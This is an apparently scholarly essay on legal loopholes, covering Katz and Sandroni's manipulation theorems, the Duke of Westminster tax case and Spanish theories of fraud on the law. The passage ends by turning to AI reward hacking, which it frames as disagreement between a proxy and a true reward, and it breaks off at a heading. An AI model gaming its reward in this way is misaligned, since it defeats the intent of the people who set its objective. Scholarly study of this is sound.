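If the share falls to 80, the put is worth 20. If it rises to 130, the owner loses 30 on the call. Either way the owner ends up with 100. A tax due only on a sale would treat this position differently from a sale, although anyone can check by arithmetic that the two are equivalent. The criterion also solves the problem about deadlines, because an asset sold on day 366 has carried one more day of risk than one sold on day 365, so the two sales are not equivalent.

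Partnoy uses the same idea to explain why such gaps last. Suppose a bank that owns a $100 share must hold extra capital at a cost of 1%, while a derivative with the same payoffs carries a charge of 0.5%. The share then costs the bank $101 in total, and the derivative costs $100.50. This 50-cent difference lasts as long as the rules do, because trading doesn't change a capital requirement. In an ordinary market, traders would buy the cheaper position and sell the more expensive one until the prices were equal.

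The criterion works only if the cash flows exclude regulatory costs such as taxes. Partnoy acknowledges that someone might call two goods non-equivalent simply because one of them is taxed. Under that reading, no loophole could exist, because any difference in tax would make the goods non-equivalent.

The criterion does not specify whose cash flows count. In the asset example, the holder's own income falls from 100 to 0 after the gift, and only the family's total is unchanged. The criterion also omits everything except money. The shareholder with the two options still owns the share and can usually vote it, whereas someone who had sold it could not. The omissions are larger outside finance. Before a strict European privacy law took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Pollman counts this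 as regulatory arbitrage. The users paid Facebook the same as before but had weaker legal protection, which was the law's entire subject.

The criterion also fails to exclude choices that governments offer openly. A donor who gives $1,000 to a charity has the same cash flow before tax as one who gives $1,000 to a friend. Many countries let only the first donor deduct the gift, and hardly anyone would call the deduction a loophole. Explaining why the recipient matters requires mentioning what the deduction is for.

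Cauble's *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies* (2017) describes financial instruments issued by banks that count as debt for tax purposes but as equity, meaning owners' capital, under the rules on how much capital a bank must hold. The payments are identical under both sets of rules because there is only one instrument. Cauble concludes that such inconsistency is not necessarily a problem. A bank regulator may care whether the instrument can absorb losses, and a tax authority whether the payments on it resemble interest, so each can have a good reason to classify it differently. Alchourrón and Bulygin called a choice of which features matter for a rule a hypothesis of relevance, and it is hard to defend one without saying what the rule is meant to achieve.

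## The view that loopholes follow from the way law combines its criteria

Most laws have several aims, which can conflict. The law of self-defence lets people resist an attack, but it is also meant to prevent unnecessary deaths, including the attacker's. Leo Katz, an American legal theorist, argues that most loopholes come from combining aims like these, so lawmakers could not remove them by choosing better words. Katz argued this in 2010 by comparing legal rules to voting rules, and later developed the argument into a set of theorems with the economist Alvaro Sandroni.

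### Katz's counterexamples to the mismatch account

In the blog post *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, Katz argues that people exploit loopholes even where bad drafting cannot be the cause. Jesuits advised a man who wanted to fight a duel to let his opponent know where and when he would be out walking, so that the fight would count as self-defence. Talmudic scholars recommended that Jews hire a gentile to turn on the lights on the Sabbath. The mismatch account implies that these believers were exploiting careless wording by God, but they did not see themselves as doing so.

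People also exploit loopholes under dictatorships. In the early 1980s, Poles protested against the suppression of the trade union Solidarity by strolling along the main promenade with their hats on backwards during the official news broadcast. The government did not know how to stop them. In 1988, East German pupils found an embarrassing love poem, addressed to a machine gun, in the army's newspaper and pinned it to the school noticeboard with a caption saying how deeply it had impressed them. A dictatorship is not bound by the wording of its own laws, so Katz thinks a gap between wording and purpose cannot explain why such protests work.

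Katz's last example comes from private life, where he, like many people, finds it easier to mislead someone than to lie, even when he has no legal penalty to fear. This preference doesn't come from a statute that bans deception but accidentally leaves out misleading statements.

These examples are less damaging than Katz suggests, because a rule can miss its purpose even if nobody drafted it. The simple rule "Do not lie" covers much deception but not all of it, so a person who lives by it can still mislead others with a fairly clear conscience. The Polish government could have banned backward hats, but the ban would have punished people who were not protesting and made the government look ridiculous. It faced the familiar choice between a rule that covers too much and one that covers too little. The religious cases are harder to explain this way, although even a perfect author might give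 blunt rules to readers who make mistakes.

### Voting cycles and agenda manipulation

Katz's own explanation, in *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, starts with the "killer amendment". This is a change to a bill that a majority supports, but that leads a majority to reject the bill as amended. Danaher's *Legal Loopholes and Voting Paradoxes* (2018) retells an example from Katz's book *Why the Law Is So Perverse*. A law school is about to vote on fining professors €100 for each day they are late in marking exams. The faculty has three factions of equal size:

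| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radicals | €1,000 fine | €100 fine | No fine |
| Moderates | €100 fine | No fine | €1,000 fine |
| Conservatives | No fine | €1,000 fine | €100 fine |

The radicals and moderates prefer a €100 fine to no fine, so the proposal would pass by two to one. But the radicals and conservatives prefer €1,000 to €100, and the moderates and conservatives prefer no fine to €1,000. Each faction has a consistent ranking, yet the majority's preferences form a cycle:

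€1,000 beats €100, €100 beats no fine, and no fine beats €1,000

The faculty's worst procrastinator exploits this by proposing a first vote on raising the fine to €1,000. The amendment passes. The faculty then votes between €1,000 and no fine, and no fine wins. He has broken no rule, and everyone has voted sincerely. In a cycle like this, the option that enters at the last vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result.

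The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a rule must turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. The group must prefer A to B if everyone does, and its ranking of A and B must not depend on how people rank a third option. Arrow showed that only a dictatorship, which copies one voter's ranking, satisfies these conditions.

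Katz treats the principles behind a law as if they were voters. *Public Choice and Law's Either/Or Inclination*, Levmore's 2012 review of Katz's book, explains how this works for self-defence. One principle allows people to do what it takes to protect their rights, and another opposes disproportionate punishment of the attacker. When the victim can only kill or submit to injury, the law follows the first principle and permits both. When the victim can also retreat safely, the law follows the second and forbids killing. Adding the option to retreat therefore changes how the law ranks killing and submitting. Someone who wants to kill an enemy can exploit this by arranging for the enemy to attack where there is no safe retreat. Katz concludes that loopholes are "the exact analogue of the killer amendment".

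The book did not show that the match was exact. Huang (2013) observes that Katz never defines "loophole" and does not show precisely how Arrow's theorem produces one. Levmore adds that a single decision-maker, unlike a group of voters, could stay consistent by giving each option a score. Katz's papers with Sandroni partly answer both critics by defining manipulation exactly and explaining why a scoring system would make bad law.

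### Manipulation by contraction and by expansion

Katz and Sandroni model a legal system as a function L that takes a set of options B and returns L(B), the set of options in B that are legal. At least one option is always legal. The function does not depend on penalties or on the person's reasons.

Now compare an option set B with a larger set B* that contains it. A law is manipulable by contraction if removing options can make an illegal option x legal while at least one of the options that were legal before is still available:

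x ∈ L(B), x ∉ L(B*), and L(B*) ∩ B ≠ ∅

The last condition excludes cases where the person has lost every legal option, since the law then has to permit something new. A law is manipulable by expansion if adding options can make an option x in B legal:

x ∉ L(B), but x ∈ L(B*)

A law is manipulable if either is possible and "extremely manipulable" if both are. (The 2022 working paper prints "expansion" twice in its formal definitions of these terms, where the second should be "contraction".)

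The main example of contraction is duress, the defence available to someone who commits a crime under a serious threat. The law lets a man join a bank robbery if criminals threaten to burn him severely unless he does, but not if they threaten only to destroy a manuscript he has worked on for years.

| Options available | Legal options |
|---|---|
| Join the robbery, suffer burns | Both |
| Suffer burns, lose the manuscript | Both |
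| Join the robbery, lose the manuscript | Lose the manuscript |
| All three | Suffer burns, lose the manuscript |

When all three options are available, the man may not join the robbery, because he could give up the manuscript instead. If he can no longer give it up, joining becomes legal, even though he can still choose the burns. He might create this situation by locking the manuscript away where the criminals cannot reach it.

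Katz and Sandroni find the same pattern in asylum and bankruptcy law. A visitor to the United States who could live quietly under a dictatorship at home has no right to stay. If the visitor publicly criticizes the home government, living quietly there is no longer possible, and the visitor may gain the right to asylum. A debtor must use ordinary savings to pay creditors, but the law permits non-payment if the debtor exchanges those savings for assets that creditors cannot seize, such as a pension.

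Robbery is an example of expansion. An owner whose only options are to hand over some property or kill the robber is not allowed to kill. If the robber will seriously injure an owner who refuses, the owner has a third option, which is to keep the property and suffer the injury. In Katz and Sandroni's reading of the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft criminal code, killing the robber may then be legal, and the code does not require the owner to hand over the property instead.

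### The Manipulation Theorem

The central result identifies the laws that avoid both kinds of manipulation. A law is non-manipulable if and only if a single ranking of all possible options generates its verdicts. In other words, there must be a function u that gives each option a number such that, for every option set B,

x ∈ L(B) if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in B

Such a law is in effect a single ranking of all the options. People must choose the highest-ranked option available to them and may follow their own preferences only when several options tie for the top.

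Katz and Sandroni present the theorem as a restatement of a 1971 result by the economist Amartya Sen, who studied when a person's choices fit a single ranking. Sen's property α, which rules out expansion, says that an option chosen from a set is also chosen from any subset that contains it. His property β(+), which rules out contraction, says that if x is chosen from a set containing y, and y is chosen from a larger set that includes the first, then x is also chosen from the larger set.

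A single ranking prevents manipulation. If x is legal in the larger set, nothing there outranks it, so nothing in the smaller set does either. Adding options therefore never makes an illegal option legal. Contraction doesn't either, as long as some option y that was legal in the larger set is still available. Any x that is legal in the smaller set ranks at least as high as y, and y is at the top of the larger set, so x was already legal there.

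The proof of the converse starts with a non-manipulable law and ranks x at least as high as y whenever x is legal in a choice between the two. This ranking would be inconsistent only if x were legal against y, and y against z, but x were illegal against z. When all three options are available, at least one must be legal. If z is legal, y must be too, or else removing x would make y legal while z remained. If y is legal, x must be too, by the same reasoning. So x is legal among the three. It must then be legal against z alone, because otherwise adding y would make it legal.

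The duress table fails the test because its first two rows require the robbery, the burns and the loss of the manuscript to rank equally, but its third row puts losing the manuscript above joining the robbery.

### Why a reasonable law does not follow one ranking

The theorem does not by itself show that any good law is manipulable, since lawmakers could try to write a master list. Katz and Sandroni argue that nobody would want to live under one. Their argument rests on two requirements, autonomy and responsiveness. Autonomy means that people may choose freely between at least some options that affect only themselves. Responsiveness means that whether someone may harm others depends on how much that person would otherwise suffer.

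Let x be joining the robbery, y suffering burns and z losing the manuscript. The choice between y and z affects only the man himself, so autonomy makes both legal. A single ranking must then give them equal rank, u(y) = u(z), and it follows that

x ∈ L({x, y}) if and only if x ∈ L({x, z})

The law therefore either allows the man to join the robbery to save his manuscript or forbids him to join it even to escape severe burns, and a responsive law would do neither.

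An earlier paper, *The Inevitability and Ubiquity of Cycling in All Feasible Legal Regimes* (Katz and Sandroni, 2016), makes the same point about negligence. Suppose a person is free to choose between two courses of action when nobody else is affected, and one is worth a million dollars to them and the other one dollar. If both expose a stranger to the same risk, a law based on a single ranking must permit both or forbid both. This also answers Levmore's suggestion about scores, because a scoring system is a ranking and so achieves consistency only by giving up autonomy or responsiveness.

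Another possible repair is to base the defence on how much each loss matters to the particular person. The man who treasures his manuscript could then plead duress when criminals threaten it, but not when they threaten his body. Katz and Sandroni reply that he would then have a stronger legal right to protect the manuscript than himself, and so a reason to put it in danger instead of himself, which would bring the inconsistency back in a new form.

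The earlier paper's main theorem concerns the choices of a law-abiding person. Suppose the man's own ranking is consistent, with joining the robbery first, suffering burns second and losing his manuscript last. But the law forbids him to join the robbery to save the manuscript. He therefore chooses the robbery over burns, burns over losing the manuscript, and losing the manuscript over the robbery. According to the Legal Cycling Theorem, a legal system with at least three options can produce such cycles unless one ranking generates its verdicts. An extended version covers larger option sets, where a person's choice between two options may reverse when a third becomes available.

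Cycles like this give people a reason to take indirect routes. In Katz and Sandroni's admittedly contrived illustration, the man pays off the criminals with money borrowed from a loan shark. When he cannot repay the loan, the loan shark threatens him with violence unless he commits a serious crime. He commits the crime, most likely with a valid defence of duress, and keeps his manuscript.

A law can be manipulable however it settles a three-way choice, and the way it settles the choice can determine whether the manipulation works by removing options (contraction) or adding them (expansion). Suppose a person can save only one of three things: his own body, a gadget that nobody else cares about, or a venerable cathedral. When only two are in danger, he may choose freely between his body and the gadget, and between his body and the cathedral, but he must save the cathedral rather than the gadget.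 One view is that he may save the gadget when all three are in danger, because the law already lets him sacrifice the cathedral for his body, and the choice between body and gadget is his own business. Adding the option of saving his body then makes it legal to save the gadget. The opposite view is that anyone who lets the cathedral be damaged must at least protect himself. Saving the gadget is then illegal when all three are in danger, but becomes legal if the option of saving the cathedral is removed.

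The argument depends heavily on the word "reasonable." Katz and Sandroni prove what follows from autonomy and responsiveness, but they rely on examples to show that every reasonable legal system has both. The examples are persuasive because they involve doctrines so basic that a legal system without them would have to treat a threat of severe burns like a threat to a manuscript.

### How consistent doctrines combine into a manipulable law

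A law can become manipulable even if each of its parts is consistent. Katz and Sandroni define a doctrine as a partial law that covers only some option sets. A single ranking generates each doctrine's verdicts, so no doctrine is manipulable on its own. They impose one condition on how a legal system combines doctrines, called doctrinal unanimity. When one or more doctrines apply to an option set and all of them agree, the law must adopt their verdict.

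The Interaction Theorem states that, with at least three options and two doctrines, no method of combining doctrines that respects unanimity can guarantee a law that is not extremely manipulable. To prove it, Katz and Sandroni construct two doctrines that make the law extremely manipulable under every such method. A variation on one of their emergency-room examples has the same structure. Ann has the worst injuries, Ben's are less serious and Carl's are the mildest. Ann was hurt while attacking Carl. One doctrine gives priority to the most seriously injured patient, but it does not apply when an attacker and the attacker's victim are both waiting. A second doctrine applies only in that situation and forbids treating the attacker first.

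| Patients waiting | Doctrine that applies | Who may go first |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | Severity | Ann |
| Ben and Carl | Severity | Ben |
| Ann and Carl | Attacker not first | Carl |
| Ann, Ben and Carl | Attacker not first | Ben or Carl |

The first doctrine fits the ranking Ann, Ben, Carl. The second fits a ranking with Ben and Carl tied above Ann. Only one doctrine applies in each row, so unanimity determines the result in every row. When Ann and Ben are waiting, Ben may not go first, but he may if Carl joins them, which is manipulation by expansion. When all three are waiting, Ann may not go first, but she may if Carl leaves, which is manipulation by contraction. The Combination Theorem, a parallel result in the 2016 paper, shows that no method respecting unanimity can guarantee a law free of cycles.

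A cycle of this kind occurs in property law when a landowner sells the same land three times. The first buyer doesn't record the sale in the land register. The second buyer records, but knows about the first sale. The third buyer records later and doesn't know about the first sale. The first buyer has priority over the second because the second acted in bad faith. The second has priority over the third because the second recorded earlier, and the third has priority over the first because the first never recorded. The first buyer would therefore lose a lawsuit against the third alone. But if the first buyer would win a case involving all three, the first could win by bringing the second into the lawsuit.

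The theorem shows that no method of combining doctrines is safe in every case, but two doctrines that happen to fit the same ranking can combine without trouble. Levmore complained that Katz's book does not explain when law will be perverse and when it will be straightforward. The same complaint applies to the theorem, which gives no estimate of how often real doctrines combine badly.

Cycles can also arise from sources other than conflicting doctrines. Feddersen, Sandroni and Katz model a fully rational lawmaker who anticipates how people will respond to the law. If the maximum penalties can deter only some acts, and the lawmaker's preferences conflict with the citizen's in a particular way, the best available law can still lead to cyclic choices.

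### Why anti-evasion rules have limited success

Legal systems have many rules against manoeuvres like these. Courts can undo transfers that a debtor makes on the eve of bankruptcy. The doctrine of *actio libera in causa* deals with people who create the conditions for their own defence, and could apply to the man who borrowed from the loan shark.

Such rules make legality depend on the past as well as the present. For example, a law might deny self-defence to anyone who had an escape route and removed it. Someone planning a killing could then choose a meeting place that never had an escape route. If the law took account of that choice too, the person could prepare still earlier. Katz and Sandroni note that debtors often succeed with this tactic by transferring assets to favoured creditors long enough before bankruptcy.

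To find out what would stop evasion completely, they use a model with two periods. A person starts with a menu of option sets, selects one of them in the first period, and chooses an option from it in the second. The law can be evaded if some option is illegal in one set on the menu and legal in another. A law is "strict" if each option has a fixed status v(x), equal to 1 or 0, such that

x is legal if and only if v(x) = 1

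whichever option set the person selected. The Anti-Evasion Proposition states that a law cannot be evaded if and only if it is strict.

Strictness requires more than a single ranking. If three options have ranks 2, 1 and 0, the middle one is legal against the lowest but illegal against the highest, whereas a strict law would give it the same status in both comparisons.

Katz and Sandroni use an example to show the drawback of a law that cannot be evaded. A criminal demands the contents of a safe and threatens to reveal the owner's secrets. The law does not allow the owner to kill someone over such a threat. The owner destroys the key, and the enraged criminal turns violent, so the owner must now kill or suffer great harm. Under a law that cannot be evaded, killing would still be illegal, however great the harm.

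The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definition of evasion. If no option ever changes status from one set to another, every option has a fixed status, which is what strictness means. The definition also compares only the sets on one menu. A law could therefore be strict for the safe's owner and still allow self-defence to a victim whose menu never included a peaceful way out. But if the menu included choices from far enough back, few people would qualify, since most victims could at some point have stayed at home.

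Katz and Sandroni accept that partial anti-evasion rules reduce manipulation, but they doubt that such rules are easy to justify. If the law prefers the first buyer when all three are in court, it is hard to see why that buyer should not bring in the second. Without a single ranking, it is also harder to identify an overall goal that this manoeuvre defeats.

Katz goes further and argues that a lawyer who exploits a loophole deserves no more blame than a parliamentarian who uses a killer amendment. Huang rejects this inference because, even if loopholes are unavoidable, a lawyer still chooses whether to use a particular one for a particular client and is responsible for that choice.

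### What the definition includes and leaves out

Manipulability is a much weaker condition than having a loophole that somebody uses. It requires only that an option be illegal in one option set and legal in another, with the sets related in the right way. Self-defence law counts as manipulable because killing is illegal when retreat is possible and legal when it is not. It does not matter who made retreat impossible, so the law would count as manipulable even if everyone who ever relied on the defence had been trapped by their attacker. The theorems therefore show that opportunities for abuse are unavoidable, but not that abuse is common or that using the defence is suspicious.

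Another worry is that the model reduces a series of events to a single choice. In the robbery example, the owner gains the right to kill because an extra option appears on a list. Katz and Sandroni acknowledge that a real case would more naturally happen in steps: the owner resists with moderate force, the robber responds with a deadly attack, and the owner kills the robber to survive.

A second model, called resequencing, addresses this. A route is a chain of choices that leads from one option to another, with each option still available when the next choice arises. A route is legal if every step leads to a legal option. It is "mixed" if every step starts from a legal option but at least one leads to an illegal one. A law is manipulable through resequencing if a legal route and a mixed route connect the same two options. For example, killing the robber immediately, when moderate force would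 be enough, gives a mixed route. Resisting first and killing the robber after he or she attacks gives a legal route to the same end.

The Equivalence Proposition states that a law is manipulable through resequencing if and only if it is manipulable by contraction, expansion or both. Part of the proof considers a law generated by one ranking. Each step of a legal route then leads to an option that ranks at least as high as the one before, so the end ranks no lower than the start. A mixed route has at least one step down the ranking and none up, so its end ranks below its start. A legal route and a mixed route therefore cannot have the same start and end.

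This answers the worry about compression well, because it shows that modelling the steps separately would not change which legal systems are manipulable. It does not help distinguish abuse from ordinary use, since an owner who hoped the robber would give up follows the same legal route as one who wanted an excuse to kill.

A critic might also deny that the options stay the same from one set to another. Using deadly force to save one's life could be a different act from using it to save a manuscript, and if so, the cycle disappears. Katz and Sandroni reply that splitting options in this way could explain away any inconsistency. It would also make some options impossible to compare, because lawful deadly force is not an option when only a manuscript is at stake. Their most convincing reply is that describing the acts as different does not change people's incentives. A climber may not break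 into a mountain cabin for equipment before a climb he could abandon. If he climbs first and is then stranded, he may break in to get down safely, so he still has an incentive to climb first.

The asset example shows the opposite problem, that the definition can miss a candidate loophole. A ranking that ties keeping and giving above hiding generates all the legal verdicts, so this small law is non-manipulable. Yet Katz and Sandroni count such gifts as circumvention.

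Resequencing can include the gift if the model also lets the holder sign over only the income and treat it as taxable to the relative. The law does not allow this while the holder keeps the asset. Signing over the income could then be an illegal route to the same result that the gift reaches legally, in which the family has the income and pays 10 in tax. But the holder gives up the asset only by making the gift, so treating the two results as the same requires a judgement that they are equivalent in substance, which the theorems do not supply.

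## The view that no act is both permitted and a loophole

The mismatch account, the equivalence account and Katz and Sandroni's account define loopholes differently, but under all three an act can be both lawful and a loophole. Some lawyers deny this, for one of two opposite reasons. One group holds that an act the law permits is simply permitted, and that people who call it a loophole only mean they would prefer a different law. The other holds that the law never fully permitted the act, because law contains principles as well as rules and the principles forbid it.

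### The Duke of Westminster's gardener

The best-known statement that permitted acts are simply permitted comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (1935). The Duke owed surtax, an additional tax on large incomes. He could deduct annual payments he was bound by deed to make, but not his servants' wages. From 1930 he signed deeds promising weekly sums to roughly a hundred employees in recognition of their past service. Each deed ran for seven years or until one of the parties died, and the Duke had to pay whether or not the employee kept working for him.

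The deed entitled Frank Allman, a gardener, to 38 shillings a week. Allman had previously earned 60 shillings a week, according to Lord Atkin, one of the judges. The deed left him free to claim his full wage as well, for a total of 98 shillings, but the Duke's solicitors wrote that they expected him to take only enough extra to match his old wage. Allman signed an acknowledgement, kept gardening and still received 60 shillings a week. The tax authorities argued that the 38 shillings were, in substance, wages.

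The judges decided for the Duke by four to one. Lord Tomlin wrote that "every man is entitled if he can to order his affairs" so as to owe less tax, and that nobody can make him pay more if he succeeds. Lord Russell added that a person is taxable "only by the plain words of a statute", and not because his case seems to fall within its spirit.

Lord Tomlin thought that the substance of a transaction consists of the legal rights and duties it creates, and he allowed that a court could disregard documents that merely hid a different transaction. Everyone agreed that these deeds were genuine. Lord Macmillan pointed out that they exposed the Duke to a risk, since a servant could take a job elsewhere and keep collecting the weekly payment. The deed and the old wage were therefore not equivalent by Partnoy's criterion, which compares cash flows in every possible future, although Allman received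 the same money as long as he stayed.

Lord Atkin dissented on narrow grounds. He called the deeds a "device" for avoiding surtax, but agreed that rich and poor alike may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, and that a court must not go beyond the legal effect of the documents. He thought the letter and the acknowledgement formed a contract under which Allman accepted the 38 shillings as part payment of his 60-shilling wage. He sided with the Duke over another employee, Detmar Blow, who had a deed for £2,000 a year but had received no such letter.

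The American tax scholar Joseph Isenbergh defended a similar position in *Musings on Form and Substance in Taxation* (1982). He criticized the doctrines that let American courts look past a transaction's form, as the Supreme Court did in *Gregory v. Helvering*. The criticism is strongest where a legal category exists only because a statute defines it. A tax-free corporate reorganization is such a category, so it is unclear what a court would look for behind a transaction that meets the definition.

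This view, called the Westminster view here, rests on two arguments. The argument from fair notice is that people can plan only if they can work out the consequences of an act beforehand. The Duke could not have learned from the statute how a future judge would interpret its spirit. Lord Tomlin borrowed an old image to contrast the law's straight "metwand", or measuring rod, with the "crooked cord of discretion". The argument from the separation of powers is that the legislature decides who pays tax, so a court that extends a tax by analogy imposes one that no legislature has voted for. Lord Russell quoted an earlier judge, Lord Cairns, to show that the principle also works against taxpayers, because anyone who falls within the letter of a tax law must pay, however great the hardship.

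### From apparent permission to final prohibition

In *Ilícitos atípicos* ("atypical wrongs"), the Spanish legal philosophers Atienza and Ruiz Manero (2000) reject the assumption that a legal text settles what the law permits. They divide the law into rules and principles. A rule gives a definite answer whenever a closed list of conditions holds. A principle, such as freedom of contract or equal treatment, gives a judge a reason to weigh against other reasons. An ordinary wrong breaks a rule, while an atypical wrong complies with a rule that permits it but breaks a principle, either one that justifies the rule or another that outweighs it. The permission is therefore only apparent, and the final verdict depends on how the judge weighs the reasons.

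This theory builds on Alchourrón and Bulygin's idea of an axiological gap, where the law does not take account of a property that ought to count. They treated "ought to count" as a criticism from outside the law. Atienza and Ruiz Manero take the standard from the law's own principles, so a judge who fills the gap is correcting the law's rules by the law's own values. Those values need not be good. For example, Spain did not allow divorce under Franco, and on Atienza and Ruiz Manero's analysis, a Spaniard who took another nationality to get divorced was committing an atypical wrong.

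They describe three kinds of atypical wrong that begin with a permissive rule. Abuse of rights occurs when someone exercises a right and causes unjustified harm that no rule forbids. The harm is unjustified if the person had no serious and legitimate aim, or if it is excessive. In a case the Spanish Supreme Court decided in 1944, a consortium with a licence to take sand from Barcelona's beaches dug beside a power station. The digging removed the station's natural protection against the river and the sea, and storms then damaged the station. The consortium had to pay compensation. Abuse of rights therefore covers more than loopholes, because the consortium wanted sand and wasn't trying to get around a law.

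Misuse of power is the equivalent wrong for public bodies, which may use their powers only for the purposes the law assigns to them. In the 1860s the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled against a prefect who had the power to regulate vehicles outside a railway station. The prefect had used that power to protect one transport company's monopoly.

Fraud on the law is the closest of the three to a loophole. Despite the name, it need not involve deceit. The Roman jurist Paulus described it as keeping to the words of a law while getting round its meaning. It requires a legal power, such as the power to sell, give or bequeath property, and it has this structure:

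act → legal result → further consequence

Spanish textbooks say that one norm covers the act while another forbids what the act brings about. Atienza and Ruiz Manero think this is too vague. If a rule prohibited the act's legal result, the act would be an ordinary violation. They instead require a principle that condemns the further consequence.

Their main example concerns secured loans. Spanish law does not let a lender keep the borrower's pledged property when the borrower fails to pay; the lender must have it sold, usually at auction. To avoid this rule, the parties replace the pledge with a sale. Suppose someone needs 1,000 and owns a painting worth 3,000. The owner "sells" the painting to the lender for 1,000, with the right to buy it back for 1,000 within a year. If the owner cannot raise the money, the lender keeps a painting worth 2,000 more than the debt. The table sets out the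 reasoning and applies the same steps to the asset example, assuming that the relevant principle prevails there too.

| Step | Sale with a right to buy back | Gift of the asset |
|---|---|---|
| A rule permits the act | Owners may sell on these terms | Owners may give property away |
| The act has a legal result | The lender owns the painting | The relative owns the asset |
| The result has a further consequence | The lender gains 2,000 at the expense of the borrower and other creditors | The family keeps the income and pays 10 instead of 40 |
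| A principle condemns the consequence | Fair balance between borrower, lender and other creditors | Taxing whoever controlled the asset at the moment of choice |
| Weighing produces a new rule | Nobody may use such a sale as security for a loan | Nobody may use such a gift to lower the tax |
| The court applies the new rule | The lender must follow the procedure for pledges | The holder owes 40 |

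Fraud on the law can also occur when there is no evaded rule for the court to apply. Before Spain's general election of March 2000, the party EH urged people to abstain, but it also registered candidates and tried to claim the free use of public media that the law gives parties standing for election. Atienza and Ruiz Manero consider this a clear fraud on the law. The remedy would be to declare that a party with no real intention of standing may not use its registration to get those benefits.

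### What each view predicts for the asset example

On the Westminster view, the holder who gives the asset away owes nothing and the relative owes 10, because the gift is genuine and the statute taxes the owner, who is now the relative. It does not matter that the family still shares the income, just as it did not matter that Allman still took home 60 shillings.

Under the atypical-wrong view, the answer depends on how far the freedom to choose extends. Atienza and Ruiz Manero distinguish fraud on the law from legitimate tax saving, which Spanish lawyers call *economía de opción*. Choosing the cheaper of two legal routes is legitimate if the freedom to choose, properly understood, includes avoiding the tax on the other route, and fraud on the law if it does not. The holder therefore owes 40 if the principle of taxing whoever had control outweighs the freedom to give property away, and nothing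 if it does not. Even if the holder owes the tax, the relative could keep the asset, because the court sets the gift aside only to the extent that it leads to the condemned consequence.

The difference can be stated with the mismatch account's sets C (acts that defeat the law's purpose) and F (acts that the law forbids). Supporters of the Westminster view fix F by reading the rules and deny that C has any legal importance. Supporters of the atypical-wrong view replace F with a larger set F*, which includes whatever the principles forbid after weighing. If weighing catches every act that defeats the law's purpose, then

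C ∖ F* = ∅

and no loopholes remain.

### Why legislatures close loopholes

The Westminster view has trouble explaining how closing a loophole differs from an ordinary change of policy. If the gift was simply permitted, a statute that taxes the holder at 40 looks like any other policy change, such as a rise in the rate from 40% to 45%. But a legislature that raises the rate wants more revenue than before, whereas one that closes a loophole may want what it wanted all along and have found that its wording did not achieve it.

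A defender can reply that the Westminster view concerns what courts may do, not whether legislators regret the result. "The Duke's deeds reduced his tax" and "Parliament would have prevented this if it had thought of it" can both be true. Alchourrón and Bulygin's approach leads to the same separation. Atienza and Ruiz Manero (2009) explain in *La derrotabilidad y los límites del positivismo jurídico* that this approach implies that the killer in *Riggs v. Palmer* was legally entitled to inherit, and that anyone who objects is criticizing the law rather than describing it.

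The reply is sound, but anyone who makes it concedes that loopholes exist. They accept that some lawful acts defeat a law's purpose by the legislature's own standards, and those acts are loopholes under the mismatch account. The Westminster view then becomes only a claim about who should close loopholes. Even that claim has lost support in Britain, where Stevens (2013) describes the Duke of Westminster principle as "no longer sacrosanct".

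### When a principle outweighs a clear text

The atypical-wrong view has the opposite problem. If principles can overturn any permission, rules seem to have no effect. The Italian legal philosopher Bruno Celano objected that, on this theory, an act's legality depends only on the balance of principles.

Atienza and Ruiz Manero reply that Celano left some principles off the scales. Following a clear rule makes decisions predictable and leaves choices with the body that the constitution entrusted with them. These are "institutional" principles, and they count in favour of the rule even when its result is bad. If S is the weight of the principles that favour departing from the rule and I is the weight of the institutional principles that favour following it, a judge may depart from the rule only when

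S > I

Atienza and Ruiz Manero give an example in which the rule permitting the act survives. Spain's General Council of the Judiciary appoints senior judges by vote, and its members need not give reasons. The constitution requires appointment on merit, but letting members vote without explanation makes it easier to reward political allies. Atienza and Ruiz Manero accept that the case has every element of a misuse of power except the last, which is a balance of principles strong enough to create a new prohibition. A court that required members to explain their votes would be taking over a decision that the legislature had already made.

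This answers Celano, but it also allows some acts to be both permitted and loopholes. When a council member votes for a political ally without giving reasons, the law finally permits the vote, even though it defeats the purpose of the power to appoint. The act is in C but not in F*. Criminal law contains further examples. Atienza and Ruiz Manero hold that fraud on the law has no place there, because a liberal state must define crimes in rules that people can read in advance. Someone who finds a gap in a criminal statute therefore goes free, however plainly the act defeats the statute's purpose. The atypical-wrong view removes only loopholes bad enough to outweigh the value of sticking to the text, which is close to the result of Schauer's presumption in favour of rules.

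The formula also provides no way to measure S and I, and people who accept it can disagree about simple cases. Madrid once required residents to prove they had paid their vehicle tax before they could get a parking permit. In 1987 the Spanish Supreme Court held that the city had misused a power meant for managing traffic. Atienza and Ruiz Manero think the court was wrong, because making people pay a tax they owe does not harm them unjustifiably. They also concede that the line between fraud on the law and legitimate tax saving is often highly controversial. José Antonio Rovira, who opposed extending abuse of rights to constitutional rights, warned that the doctrine mainly increases the power of judges. Atienza and Ruiz Manero reply that any constitution containing principles already requires judges to weigh them. This is true, but it does not make the outcome easier for a taxpayer to predict.

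Fair notice also raises the question of when the prohibition begins. Atienza and Ruiz Manero write that weighing generates a new rule. If the rule is new when the court announces it, the holder acted lawfully and the court changed the law afterwards. Ataoglu Colonnello (2020), in *Atypical torts*, argues that the theory is really about how interpreters build implied exceptions into rules. If those exceptions were there from the start, the gift only seemed to be permitted, but the holder still could not have found the exception in the text.

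The strongest defence on this point is that a court that finds fraud on the law usually takes away the advantage without imposing a punishment. The holder who gave the asset away would owe 40, the same as for keeping it, so the lack of warning does less harm than it would in a criminal trial. It still harms the holder, who has permanently given up an asset for a tax saving that never came.

Even perfect weighing would not remove the opportunities that Katz and Sandroni describe, because final verdicts that respect autonomy and responsiveness can still be manipulated if they depend only on the available options.

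## Hackability as disagreement between two rankings

Katz and Sandroni trace manipulation to laws that do not follow a single ranking of the options. A reward function always follows one, so reward hacking must have a different source. Skalse and colleagues attribute it to disagreement between two rankings, one from the true reward and one from the proxy.

### The definition

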